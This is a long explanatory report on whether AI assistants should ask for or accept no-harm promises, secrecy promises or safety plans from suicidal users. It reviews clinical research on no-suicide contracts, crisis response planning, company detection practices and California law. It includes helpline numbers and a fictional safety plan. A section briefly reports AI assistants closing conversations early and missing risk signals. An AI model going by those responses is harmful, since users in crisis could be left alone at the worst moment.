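# Promises, secrecy and safety plans: which commitments an AI assistant should request or accept from a user in crisis

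## People in suicidal crisis, AI assistants and the commitments at issue

People who are thinking of suicide or self-harm sometimes tell an AI assistant (a general-purpose conversational system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini), and those conversations tend to produce commitments. Suppose a user has spent half an hour describing how little they want to go on, and the assistant suggests ringing a friend. The user replies, "I promise I won't do anything, just don't tell anyone." The user is promising not to act and asking the assistant to promise secrecy, and the word "just" makes the secrecy a condition of the user's promise. If the assistant replies "thank you for promising", it has accepted the user's promise and, as far as the user can tell, agreed to tell no one.

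A reader in distress now can call or text 988 in the United States or Canada, call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK or Ireland, or look up a local line in the international directory Find A Helpline.

### Five kinds of commitment

A no-harm promise is a user's spoken or written commitment not to hurt or kill themselves. Clinicians have also called it a no-suicide contract or a contract for safety, and there is no good evidence that it prevents suicide. It states an outcome but not how to achieve it. A safety plan is a short personal list of warning signs, coping steps, people, services and ways to make one's surroundings safer, which the person writes for use in a later crisis. Trials support safety plans, though mostly plans that people made with a human clinician, often with follow-up contact. In conversation, the two can be hard to tell apart. For example, "Promise me you'll call your sister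 if it gets bad" asks for a promise to take one step that could be in a safety plan.

The assistant can also make commitments, or appear to. A secrecy promise is a promise to tell nobody, whatever happens. The confidentiality a clinician owes a patient is looser because it has stated exceptions. An assistant may also promise that it will always be there, or that it will ask tomorrow how the night went. Whether it can keep those promises depends on how the company has built the product, which the model does not control.

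Advance consent is permission that a user gives while calm for someone to take a particular step in a later crisis. The step is usually alerting a person the user has named, as OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature allows. Advance consent is nearly the opposite of the secrecy promise, but the same person might want the first when calm and the second in a crisis.

It also matters who brings up the commitment. An assistant requests a commitment when it asks the user for one, and accepts a commitment when the user offers one unprompted. A request signals which answer is wanted, so the user may agree just to please the assistant or to end the questions. An offer is harder to interpret. It may show that part of the person wants to live, or it may be a way of closing the subject, and a flat refusal to hear it could feel like being called a liar. So even an assistant that never asks for no-harm promises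 needs a good way to respond when a user offers one. Thanking someone for a promise is a weaker form of acceptance than treating the promise as a reason to stop asking about tonight. Acceptance can also be tacit. If the user says "don't tell anyone" and the assistant carries on warmly without comment, the user can fairly conclude that it agreed.

### Thoughts, intent and attempts

The value of a promise depends partly on the state of the person making it, and "suicidal" covers several states. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for a workshop that the non-profit Partnership on AI held with AI companies, clinicians and people who have been suicidal, describes the range. Some people harm themselves to relieve acute emotional pain and have no wish to die. Passive ideation is wishing to be dead without intending to bring it about. Active ideation is thinking of killing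 oneself, and the range then extends to planning, intent, preparation and an attempt. People in different states can type the same promise not to act. Someone with passive thoughts is promising not to do something they never meant to do, while someone with a plan and the intent to carry it out would have to abandon that plan, and may be promising sincerely or only to end the conversation.

Saltz and Leibowicz note that people can move along this range toward crisis and back toward stability, sometimes within a single conversation. A suicidal crisis, the period in which the urge to end one's life is acute, often lasts hours or days. A promise typed at nine in the evening may therefore honestly reflect how the person feels then but be a poor guide to how they will feel at three in the morning.

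An assistant probably cannot work out whose promises to rely on, because clinicians cannot do it reliably either. Clinicians weigh what the person says, recent events such as legal trouble or isolation, access to means, and above all past self-harm and suicide attempts, which are the strongest indicators. They also use structured sets of questions, the best known being the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale. Their judgements still have a wide margin of error. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If that estimate is right, a clinician who predicted survival for all hundred would be correct about ninety-six or ninety-seven of them but would miss everyone who died by suicide.

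Assessments can also err in the other direction. A person whom a clinician has rated low-risk may act soon afterwards on thoughts they never voiced. Software has the same limit. Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today*, an analysis that followed the workshop, lists among the open problems the poor ability of any assessment to predict what a person will do. Asking about risk is still useful because the answers show what help a person needs tonight, but a person's promise is a poor reason to conclude that the risk is low.

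### How many people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the usual source for figures on scale, estimates that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". It separately estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent.

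The 0.15% rate covers only detected talk of suicide. It excludes suicidal users who never raise the matter or only hint at it, and it is affected by any errors in the detection system. OpenAI warned that because these events are so rare, small changes in measurement can move the number substantially. The rate is more than a year old, but others still build on it. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, from August 2026, applied it to 900 million users and arrived at more than 1.35 million people a week, which is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

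Larger published percentages measure something broader. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. That was up from 13.1% a year earlier and close to the 19.8% who had received professional counselling. *Barriers to understanding how many people use AI for mental health support* (Bodner, Lim and colleagues, 2026) estimated that roughly 27% of AI users in general use it for this purpose, based on reports ranging from 3% to 70%. This spread mostly reflects disagreement about what to count. McBain and colleagues, in an August 2026 *JAMA Network Open* paper summarised by the medical information service epocrates, proposed counting crisis conversations separately from clinical questions and from everyday emotional talk.

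In the RAND survey, most of the young people who used chatbots this way said they had told no one about it. Some users, then, are already keeping their chatbot use secret before either side asks for a promise of secrecy.

### What an assistant can and cannot do

An assistant in a text chat cannot examine the person or notice slurred speech or a bandage, and it usually has no access to their medical history. It therefore learns of the strongest indicators of risk only if the user mentions them. A worried therapist can telephone the next day, but an assistant usually waits for the user to write again.

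An AI assistant may also not remember earlier conversations, though this has begun to change. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later chats. The company keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. A note might record that a user spoke of suicide last week, but OpenAI does not present these summaries as a general memory, and users should not count on them to include their safety plans or promises.

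Clinicians take on a duty of care, with enforceable legal rules about when and how they must act. An AI assistant has no such professional duty, and bereaved families are now contesting in court what its maker owes to users.

NPR reported on Sophie Rottenberg, who died by suicide in February 2025 at age 29. She had confided for months in ChatGPT, which she had instructed to act as a therapist. Her parents, her closest friend and her human therapist did not know she was suicidal. When she disclosed the thoughts, ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step list that included professional help and 988. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, said she would have talked about the suicidal thoughts first, asking what they had been like that day and what had happened just before they began. She also thought the conversation called for exploring why Rottenberg did not want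 to tell her therapist, but ChatGPT answered the request without doing so. This is one case read in hindsight, and nobody can say what a different reply would have done.

Comparing the assistant with a good therapist can mislead. According to Saltz and Leibowicz, by some counts more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and some avoid helplines because they fear a call will lead to a police visit or an involuntary hospital stay. Late at night, these people may realistically have nowhere else to turn. This is a reason to want the assistant to handle these conversations well, and to take a request for secrecy seriously as information about what the person fears.

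### Detection and referral

Most AI companies respond to users in crisis in similar ways, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, has described its approach in detail. A classifier, a small AI model separate from the one talking to the user, scans the conversation for possible suicidal thoughts and also flags fiction about suicide. When it flags something, a banner appears with options to chat with a trained professional, call a helpline or find other local services. The company ThroughLine supplies the listings, which cover more than 170 countries. The main model writes its own reply, and Anthropic has trained it to respond with compassion and point the user to human support.

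Because few users show signs of suicidal intent, even an accurate classifier can flag mostly the wrong people, as can a screening test for a rare disease. A hypothetical classifier might catch 90% of users who show such signs and wrongly flag 1% of everyone else. At OpenAI's rate, 15 of every 10,000 users show these signs. The classifier would flag 13 or 14 of them and about 100 others, so roughly one flag in eight would be correct. That is tolerable if a flag only displays a banner, since an unneeded phone number does little harm, but it would be far less tolerable if each flag triggered a call to a relative.

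Companies' practices varied a good deal when Saltz and Leibowicz surveyed public policies in February 2026. On their reading, Google's Gemini redirected high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. ChatGPT combined helplines with grounding exercises, which direct attention to what a person can see, hear and touch. Meta supplied outside developers with an optional safety classifier. They found no public DeepSeek policy on the subject. To their knowledge, no company was passing self-harm cases to the police or directly to a human helper. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had given privacy as the company's reason for not involving the police. Trusted Contact came after the survey, in May 2026.

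Saltz and Leibowicz point out that a phone number is not a safety plan, and that a reply that ends the conversation may leave someone alone at the worst moment. They cite research suggesting that AI models do give such replies. Santos and colleagues compared six models in 2025 and found that few consistently kept the conversation open. Judd and colleagues tested an open-source model called OLMo and found that it became less likely to invite further talk as signs of risk accumulated, which is the reverse of what clinicians advise.

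AI assistants are known to respond less reliably in long conversations, which is where commitments tend to come up. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages involving clear risk but in only 86% of longer test conversations. Newer models have since replaced it, so the gap is more informative than the percentages themselves. Detection can also fail completely. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. Tech Times' *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed the findings.

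Under California's Senate Bill 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot engage with users unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content (AGORA, *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*). The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis line or similar service if they express suicidal thoughts. From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many of these notices they issued (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). They must use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", which the law firm ZwillGen takes to mean that simple keyword filters will not be enough. Individuals can sue for damages of at least $1,000 (Future of Privacy Forum, *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*). The annual count does not measure how many users contacted a crisis service, and the duty to refer does not settle what a chatbot may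 promise the person it is referring.

California has since added rules for children. On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills that includes limits on chatbot sessions, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) reports that the bills also penalise technology companies for harm to children.

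## The no-harm promise and its clinical record

Clinicians usually call a no-harm promise a contract, but *The Case Against No-Suicide Contracts* (Rudd, Mandrusiak and Joiner, 2006) reviewed the literature and found no uniform definition. The core element is the patient's agreement not to harm themselves, or to seek help if they feel unable to keep to that. Many versions also state how long the agreement lasts, what the patient will do in a crisis, and what responsibilities the patient and clinician have to each other. Patients may sign a document or agree aloud. *No-suicide contracts, no-suicide agreements, and no-suicide assurances* (Edwards and Sachmann, 2010) surveyed 420 mental health practitioners and found that 85% had used spoken assurances, 76% spoken agreements and 37% written contracts. Only 31% of the practitioners approached gave usable replies, so these percentages are rough.

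### From a decision to a contract

The practice is usually traced to *No-Suicide Decisions* (1973), a paper on assessing risk by Robert Drye, Robert Goulding and Mary Goulding. The paper describes asking a suicidal patient to consider a statement that begins "No matter what happens, I will not kill myself". The statement covered accidents as well as deliberate acts and had no time limit. The clinician used the patient's reaction to assess the risk. If the patient could not fully agree, the clinician asked what change would make the statement acceptable, such as replacing "at any time" with two weeks or one hour. The period the patient would accept without conditions indicated the level of risk.

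Drye and the Gouldings wanted the patient to make a decision, not a promise to the clinician. According to Roberts's *No-suicide contracts*, an article for practising psychiatrists, they preferred "I will" to "I promise" because a promise sounded to them like a child's empty reply to a demanding parent.

They were not the first to negotiate with suicidal patients. Rudd and colleagues point to similar advice from 1957 and 1967. A 2007 history by Edwards and Harries, summarised by the SLSA (Britain's Socio-Legal Studies Association), traces the practice from Gestalt therapy to volunteer crisis centres, then to brief therapies and hospital wards. As the practice spread, its purpose changed, and clinicians began to use the agreement to prevent suicide and to document that they had taken precautions, often with patients they had just met. Some hospitals included a contract in the admission papers,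 along with the laundry list and the smoking policy, according to the psychiatrist Jerome Kroll in Psychiatric Times' *No-Suicide Contracts as a Suicide Prevention Strategy* (2007).

In *The "Suicide-Prevention Contract"*, Goin (2003), writing as president of the American Psychiatric Association, objected that clinicians had turned a guide to evaluation into something they believed could prevent suicide. Drye (2005) agreed in *No Suicide Decision*, a letter to the association's newspaper, which said that the 1973 procedure "is not a contract" and endorsed the warnings against contracts in general. Yet *Inpatient suicide in psychiatric settings* (2022), a review of prevention on wards, still describes Drye's patients as having signed anti-suicide contracts.

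No-suicide contracts became routine before anyone had tested them. The nursing researcher Barbara Drew surveyed 84 Ohio hospitals for *No-Suicide Contracts to Prevent Suicidal Behavior in Inpatient Psychiatric Settings* and found that 66 used them. For *No-Suicide Contracts with Suicidal Youth*, Hansen, Heath and colleagues (2012) surveyed 229 Utah professionals who worked with young people. Half had used contracts with suicidal youth, but only eight respondents knew of a formal written policy on them. The paper also quotes 2002 guidance from the National Association of School Psychologists, which told schools, without citing research, that contracts "have been shown to be effective".

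No-harm agreements appealed to clinicians partly as a way to ease their own anxiety. The 46 psychologists who answered Davidson and colleagues (1995), in *Clinician Attitudes Toward No-Suicide Agreements*, expected agreements to do this and to help patients put off suicide until a crisis had passed. Professional bodies also put pressure on clinicians to use them. Kroll recalls that the Minnesota Board of Psychology censured a psychologist for not obtaining a contract from a patient who had threatened suicide but had not attempted it.

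### What the studies counted

Drye and the Gouldings based their case on a survey of 31 counsellors, who reported on 266 seriously suicidal patients. The counsellors recalled 20 suicides or serious attempts when they had not used the method and 4 when they had. These counts mean little without the number of patients in each group. The counsellors had also chosen when to use the method, and may have left it out in emergencies or with patients they found hard to reach. Drye and the Gouldings added that they had used it with about 600 patients without a suicide, and in 2005 Drye reported only four known deaths in more than thirty years of international use. Both figures may miss deaths, because clinicians learn of a former patient's death only if someone tells them. And if counsellors watched hesitant patients more closely, the extra care could explain a low death rate even if the statement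 itself had no effect.

Kroll (2000), in *Use of No-Suicide Contracts by Psychiatrists in Minnesota*, surveyed 514 psychiatrists by postcard about their ordinary practice and received 267 replies. Of these, 152 psychiatrists (57%) used contracts, and 62 of the 152 (41%) had had a patient who died by suicide or made a serious attempt after entering into one. The 41% is a share of psychiatrists, not patients, so it is not the rate at which contracts failed. A psychiatrist who had made contracts with two hundred patients over a career, one of whom later attempted suicide, counts the same as one who had made two contracts and seen one patient attempt suicide. Kroll also had no figures on suicides among the patients of psychiatrists who did not use contracts. The survey does show that the experience was common among psychiatrists who used contracts, and that 35 of the 152 did not think contracts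 helped.

*Clinical Correlates of Inpatient Suicide* (Busch, Fawcett and Jacobs, 2003) reviewed the hospital notes of 76 patients who had died by suicide, or been left in a vegetative state by an attempt, in hospital or soon after leaving it. Twenty-one of them (28%) had a no-suicide contract in effect. Among the 50 patients whose notes recorded an answer about suicidal thoughts, 78% had denied having any the last time the subject came up. One patient's notes from the day of death record a denial of suicidal thoughts and a spoken contract, along with severe anxiety, constant pacing and a stated fear of hurting themselves.

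Busch and colleagues found that 28% of the patients who died had a no-harm contract, so people can die while under one. Because the study had no comparison group, it cannot show whether contracts raise or lower risk. If 60% of similar patients who survived had contracts, the 28% figure would suggest that contracts protect patients, but if only 10% of survivors had them, it would suggest that contracts do harm. Busch and colleagues wrote that contracts might even help prevent suicide in some patients but that nobody can rely on them.

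For *Self-harm behavior and no-suicide contracting in psychiatric inpatient settings*, Drew (2001) reviewed the records of 650 patients at two general hospitals in Ohio and compared patients who had made no-suicide contracts with those who had not. Thirty-one patients (4.8%) had harmed themselves, about half of them with suicidal intent, and 65% of the 31 had made a contract. The odds of self-harm (the number of patients who harmed themselves divided by the number who did not) were 7.43 times as high among patients with contracts as among those without, in a statistical model that also included how tightly staff restricted each patient.

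Drew's result does not show that patients break these agreements more often than they keep them, although Rudd and colleagues cite it for that claim. About 20 patients (65% of 31) broke a contract. For that to be most of the contracts, fewer than 40 of the 650 patients could have had one, and the odds ratio would then have been above 50.

The most quoted figure on how often people keep these promises comes from Mishara and Daigle (1997), *Effects of Different Telephone Intervention Styles with Suicidal Callers*. Observers listened to 617 calls from 263 suicidal callers to two suicide prevention centres in Quebec. Volunteers at the centres were trained to seek a contract in which the caller agreed not to attempt suicide and to take some follow-up steps, including further contact with the centre. The volunteers reached a contract in 68% of calls. Mishara and Daigle say in their abstract that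 callers upheld 54% of the contracts, and Rudd and colleagues repeat this as "only 54%". But according to the detailed counts, callers upheld 332 of 418 contracts, which is 79% of contracts and 54% of all calls.

The Sherbrooke centre recorded 72% of contracts as upheld and the Montreal centre recorded 50%, but these figures are weak measures of safety. A caller who had no further contact with the centre counted as having broken the contract, even if they were safe and had found help elsewhere. Sherbrooke telephoned every caller afterwards, while Montreal waited for callers to ring back, which probably explains most of the gap. Volunteers also made contracts far more often with repeat callers (79%) than with others (49%), and someone who rings several times a week is likely to ring again with or without a promise. Mishara and Daigle knew of three callers who attempted suicide after their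 calls, but they could not know about attempts by people the centres never heard from again.

Two findings favour contracts. In *Psychiatric Inpatients' Perceptions of Written No-Suicide Agreements*, Davis, Williams and Hays (2002) surveyed 135 patients in hospital because of suicidal danger, and most rated written agreements positively. Patients who had attempted suicide several times found them less helpful than patients who had never made an attempt. These ratings are evidence of how people experience being asked, and they count against any claim that patients simply resent contracts, but they are not evidence about survival. When Buelow and Range surveyed college students in 2001, 82% recommended using a contract with a suicidal patient, yet the students ranked it lowest among the things likely to prevent a suicide.

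The other comes from a psychiatric unit for children and adolescents in Utah, where Jones and colleagues compared records from before and after the unit introduced contracts. Incidents of suicidal behaviour involved 1.94% of patients admitted in the two and a half years before and 0.17% of those admitted in the three and a half years after, but there were only seven incidents before and one after. Contracts were also only part of what changed. Staff monitored patients throughout, but they built contracting into a wider system with a decision tree, in which younger patients could earn lighter precautions through specific behaviour. The incidents also included suicidal talk. If young patients learned that talking about suicide meant losing freedoms, some may have stopped talking about it, which would have looked like an improvement in the records.

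### Why Drew's association does not show harm

Drew thought the higher rate of self-harm probably reflected which patients staff chose for contracts. Her Ohio survey supports this. Of the hospitals that used contracts, 83% generally negotiated them after a patient had expressed suicidal thoughts and 79% after self-harm. This is confounding, in which a third factor, here the patient's existing risk, makes both the contract and the self-harm more likely.

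Invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a hospital has 200 high-risk patients, 10% of whom will harm themselves, and 800 low-risk patients, 1% of whom will. Staff make contracts with 90% of the high-risk patients and 20% of the low-risk patients, and the contracts do not change anyone's risk.

| Patients | With a contract | Of whom self-harm | Without a contract | Of whom self-harm |
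|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 180 | 18 (10%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Low risk | 160 | 1.6 (1%) | 640 | 6.4 (1%) |
| All | 340 | 19.6 (5.8%) | 660 | 8.4 (1.3%) |

Within each risk group, the contract makes no difference. But across the whole hospital, patients with contracts harm themselves at more than four times the rate of patients without them, and they account for 70% of all self-harm, close to Drew's 65%. A useful contract could look bad in the same way. If contracts halved self-harm among the patients who had them, the rate among those patients would be 2.9%, still more than twice the rate among everyone else.

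Drew's model controlled for how tightly staff restricted each patient, which should capture some of the difference in risk. But restriction is a crude measure of risk, and two patients under the same restrictions can differ greatly in how close they are to harming themselves. Her data are therefore consistent with the contract being harmless, mildly helpful or harmful.

### Not shown to work, or shown not to work

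People often treat a lack of good evidence that contracts work as good evidence that they don't. Speaking of Suicide's *The Case Against No-Suicide Contracts* (2013) makes both claims in a row, and supports the claim that contracts don't work with a figure of 65% for people who attempted suicide in a psychiatric hospital. That matches Drew's figure, but only about half of Drew's patients had expressed suicidal intent. Even if they all had, the percentage could not show that contracts fail.

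To show that contracts do not work, researchers would need a study that was large enough to detect a worthwhile benefit and found none. If 2% of patients attempted suicide during a trial and a contract would halve that rate, the trial would need roughly 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual statistical threshold. Nobody has run a trial close to that size. Bryan's randomised trial with 97 soldiers compared a crisis response plan with a contract, so it cannot show whether a contract is better than nothing.

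Roberts reports that the psychiatrist Shawn Shea defends contracts by arguing that no evidence rules out their having deterred particular patients in the hands of particular clinicians, most plausibly within a long therapeutic relationship. This is true, but it is a weak reason to use a contract, since the same could be said of almost any practice that nobody has tested properly. Kroll takes a more useful position. He thinks contracts help little on average but would not ban them outright, because they may help some clinicians with some patients. A recent review by Garbacka and Bzowska (2024), *Suicide planning type interventions as an evidence based alternative for no-suicide contracts*, reached much the same view.

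The trial evidence cannot settle the matter, so the case against asking for no-harm promises has to rest on how they might do harm and whether something better is available.

### The objections and the replies to them

Critics worry most about false reassurance. They argue that clinicians take a promise as a sign of lower risk, though it is a poor one, and so relax when they should not. Busch's series supports the claim that a promise is a poor sign of lower risk, and Kroll adds that refusal is just as hard to interpret. A patient may refuse because they intend to die, but also because they are angry, want to test the relationship or need to feel in control.

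The first step depends on how the clinician behaves. A clinician can ask for a promise and keep watching as closely as before, as the staff in Utah did, and Drye's procedure gave clinicians reasons to ask more questions. In practice, though, people treat promises as reassurance. In *Doe v. Travelers Insurance*, an American case about payment for a suicidal patient's hospital stay, the insurer's reviewers cited the patient's willingness to contract for safety, and the lighter monitoring that followed, as grounds for refusing to pay. The court sided with the patient. Hoffman (2013), in *Contracting for Safety*, found 44 incident reports from Pennsylvania hospitals that mentioned such contracts, including eight about patients who later harmed themselves. These reports don't measure how often contracts fail, but Hoffman also found that many healthcare staff did not know the practice had limits.

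A promise may also make it harder for a patient to speak up later. Patients care what the clinician thinks, so after promising, admitting to suicidal thoughts can feel like admitting that they are about to let the clinician down. If they keep quiet, the clinician loses the information they most need. *Safety Planning* (2021), a review of discharge from psychiatric hospitals, gives this fear of disappointing the clinician as a reason why patients may hide a wish to die. The objection is strongest against a bare promise not to act, which does not ask the patient to tell anyone about the thoughts. Kroll defines the contract as an agreement to tell a relative or clinician about suicidal intent instead of acting on it, and under that version telling someone keeps the promise. *No-suicide contracts* (Range, Campbell and colleagues, 2002) lists better communication among the possible benefits and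 an inhibited patient among the possible harms. Nobody seems to have measured which is more common.

Someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to make a meaningful agreement. Intoxication, psychosis and severe hopelessness can impair judgement, and children raise separate questions about consent. The American Psychiatric Association's 2003 guideline, which Goin quotes, advises against contracts with patients who are agitated, psychotic, impulsive or intoxicated. Many suicidal adults are none of these, and the law presumes that adults are competent. But limiting contracts to capable patients may not solve the problem. Of the 21 patients in Busch's series who died under a contract, 14 were not psychotic. Busch and colleagues also saw symptoms ease and return within the same week, so a patient who was capable when they promised might not be capable a few days later.

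Others object that the bargain is one-sided, because the patient gives up what may feel like their only way out of the pain and often receives nothing in return. Rudd and colleagues find it hard to imagine asking this of someone they have met once or twice and have not yet helped, and they propose a commitment to treatment instead. The parties are also unequal, because a clinician may have the legal power to detain a patient who refuses. McMyler and Pryjmachuk (2008), in *Do 'no-suicide' contracts work?*, warn that clinicians may coerce patients to protect themselves as clinicians, and they report strong opposition from both patients and nurses. However, the inpatients in Davis's survey mostly liked the agreements, and a good contract can also set out what the clinician will do. It seems that patients differ and that how the clinician asks matters a great deal.

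Contracts give clinicians little of the legal protection that many hoped for. Simon (1999), in *The suicide prevention contract*, states that a contract will not clear a clinician of malpractice if the patient dies. Courts have mostly looked at the care the patient received. In *Stepakoff v. Kantar* (1985), the highest court in Massachusetts found for a psychiatrist whose patient had agreed to get in touch when suicidal, but the patient had done so several times and the psychiatrist had kept reassessing the risk. In *Reid v. Altieri* (2007), a Florida hospital had discharged a man under a contract, and his family had agreed to bring him back if the suicidal thoughts returned. When they did, the hospital turned him away. The jury found both the hospital and the physician negligent, and an expert's testimony implied that the contract had increased their responsibility.

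A no-suicide contract can occasionally help a defendant in court, though that gives a patient little reason to want one. In *Hobart v. Shin*, the Illinois Supreme Court allowed a family doctor to argue that a patient's own negligence had contributed to her death, unless she had been too ill to be responsible. The defence included her psychiatrist's testimony that she had entered into a no-suicide contract and could have called at any time.

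### When an assistant asks for the promise

An AI assistant that writes "Promise me you'll stay safe" asks for less than most of the contracts in these studies did. The sentence includes no time limit, no step to take if things get worse and nobody to call. Range and colleagues thought that good contracts were specific, individual and collaborative, and this request is none of those. The Utah unit may have benefited from its contracts, but there is little reason to expect the same benefit from one line in a chat.

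The objection about capacity is stronger for an assistant than in a clinic. The 2003 guideline advised against contracts in emergency settings and with newly admitted or unknown inpatients, because a contract depends on an established relationship with a doctor. When a user is suicidal, an assistant is nearly always dealing with an emergency and with someone it barely knows. It may not know the user's age or whether they are drunk. A user who has confided in the assistant for months may feel that they have a relationship, but the assistant may remember little of what they said.

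A no-harm promise can also create false reassurance when it is made to an AI assistant. A model has no anxiety to relieve in the way that Davidson's psychologists did, but its replies can still change after a promise. If the user types "I promise" and the assistant thanks them and returns to the homework they were discussing, it has become less vigilant, as a reassured clinician might. A parent who later reads the conversation may also take the promise as a sign that the danger has passed.

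Concealment could be more dangerous in a chat than on a ward. Nurses can see a patient pacing, but an assistant has almost no other evidence of risk when a user stops mentioning suicidal thoughts. It is less clear how many users would hide them. Some may worry less about disappointing software than about disappointing a doctor, while others may be attached enough to the assistant to worry a lot about disappointing it. The clinical studies don't show how many would, because they all involved human helpers.

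Coercion is less of a worry with an AI assistant in one respect, because the assistant cannot detain anyone and the user can close the window. But the exchange is even more one-sided. The callers in Quebec who promised not to attempt suicide also got further contact with the centre, and in Sherbrooke someone rang them back. An assistant that asks for a promise usually has nothing similar to offer. The malpractice cases are the least applicable, since they concerned the duties of doctors and hospitals, but they do suggest that a company should not expect a promise in a chat log to count for much if the rest of the conversation went badly.

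Some users may well hear the sentence as concern, as many of Davis's inpatients seem to have done. But the assistant can say it is worried about the user without asking for anything back, and it can ask directly about tonight. McMyler and Pryjmachuk likewise argued that clinicians can do the useful parts of contracting, such as checking in with patients and exploring their suicidal thoughts, without the contract.

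Repeating the request is worse than making it once. Kroll describes a rural crisis line whose counsellors could not end a call about suicide until the caller had promised not to act. One caller learned the rule and began ringing three or four evenings a week, withholding the promise for an hour or two. If an assistant kept asking until the user typed "I promise", users would more often type the words just to stop the requests than withhold them to prolong the conversation.

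## Safety plans made with a clinician

Unlike a no-harm promise, which is about whether a person will act on a suicidal urge, a safety plan lists what they will do when the urge comes back, on the assumption that it probably will. The best-known version is the Safety Planning Intervention (SPI), which the American psychologists Barbara Stanley and Gregory Brown developed from cognitive therapy for suicidal adults. A clinician and patient write the plan together, usually in one sitting.

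The clinician talks with the patient before starting on the form. In *Increasing Safety Plan Use and Reducing Suicidal Ideation Among Emerging Adults*, a pilot trial, clinicians first discussed a recent suicidal crisis with each participant. They then explained the plan using the suicide risk curve, a graph that shows the danger rising, peaking and falling. Most of the plan comes from the patient's account of the crisis, which covers what came before it, what helped and who was around.

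### The six steps

The plan opens with warning signs, meaning the thoughts, moods and habits that came before earlier crises. The person uses them to judge when to take out the plan, so they need to be specific. "Feeling low" might describe most evenings and so would not distinguish the dangerous ones.

The second step lists things the patient can do alone to take their mind off the urge, since it may come when nobody else is awake. The third lists people and places that offer distraction, and a patient who is not ready to tell anyone about the suicidal thoughts can still use it. The fourth lists people the patient would tell about the crisis and ask for help. The fifth lists professionals and crisis services, with their numbers. The last step is means safety, in which the patient and clinician agree how to put time or distance between the patient and anything they might use to harm themselves.

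The table shows a safety plan for Maya, a fictional 34-year-old delivery driver whose last two crises followed arguments about money with her ex-husband.

| Step | What Maya wrote |
|---|---|
| 1. Warning signs | I stop answering my sister's texts. I lie awake adding up what I owe. I start thinking my son would be better off with his dad. |
| 2. Things I can do alone | Have a shower, then put the radio on in the kitchen. Do the jigsaw. |
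| 3. People and places that take my mind off it | The supermarket café, open until ten. Ring Dev and ask about his band. |
| 4. People I can tell | My sister Jo. I say "it's a bad one" and she knows what I mean. If she doesn't pick up, Carol next door. |
| 5. Professionals and services | Dr Osei's clinic on weekdays. 988 at any hour, call or text. The emergency department if I can't keep myself safe. |
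| 6. Making home safer | Jo has taken away the things I have thought of using. She keeps them until she, Dr Osei and I agree that I can have them back. |

The steps run from what Maya can do alone to what needs other people, but she does not have to follow them in order. If she is in immediate danger, she should go straight to the crisis line or the emergency department. Means safety comes last on the page, but it works best if Jo acts on it the same day, before the next crisis. The detail also matters, because "Ring a friend" would leave Maya to choose a friend when she is least able to, and would give her nothing to do if the friend did not answer.

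A crisis response plan (CRP) includes much of the same content on an index card that the patient writes by hand. *Effect of crisis response planning vs. contracts for safety on suicide risk* (Bryan, Mintz and colleagues, 2017) tested two versions. The standard card listed warning signs, ways of coping alone, supportive friends and relatives, and crisis services. For the enhanced card, the therapist also asked for a story about the patient's reasons for living, and those reasons were then added to the back. In *Content Analysis of Warning Signs Identified as Part of Crisis Response Planning*, a study of 88 adults, sessions took 20 to 60 minutes. According to the trial protocol *Project Safe Guard–Trauma (PSG-T)*, means safety is not part of a CRP, although clinicians commonly discuss it in the same appointment.

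### How a plan differs from a promise

*One Size Does Not Fit All* (Jobes and Chalker, 2019) distinguishes a no-harm contract, in which the patient promises what they will not do, from a safety plan, in which they work out what they will do. The difference matters most after a lapse. If Maya hurts herself on Tuesday, she has broken a no-harm promise and may feel she has nothing to go back to. She can still use a safety plan on Wednesday, and she and Dr Osei can work out from what went wrong which step to change.

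In an interview for HCPLive's *Safety planning intervention linked to reduced suicidal behavior improved treatment engagement*, Stanley agreed that no-suicide contracts are one-sided. Patients had told her the contracts might make the clinician or the institution feel better but did little for patients. In a planning session, the clinician at least gives time and practical help.

A clinician can still turn a safety plan into a promise. If Dr Osei asked Maya to swear to follow every step, Maya would have a reason to hide any night when she followed none of them.

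### Why a plan might help

One reason the plan may help is that Maya makes her decisions beforehand. People in a suicidal crisis often struggle to think of alternatives, so the plan has them do this thinking at a calmer time. If this is right, people should benefit more when they remember the plan and use it. *Supported Decision‐Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, a systematic review, describes research by Bryan's group in which using the enhanced card more often and recalling it better were associated with lower levels of suicidal thoughts. But this association could also arise because people who feel better find it easier to remember a card and act on it.

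People are more likely to do something if they have tied it to a particular cue ("if I'm lying awake adding up debts, I'll get up and put the radio on") than if they have only decided to do it. Psychologists call this an implementation intention. In a safety plan, the warning signs are the "if" and the later steps are the "then". Experiments on everyday goals support the idea, but none of the trials below compared plans with and without warning signs.

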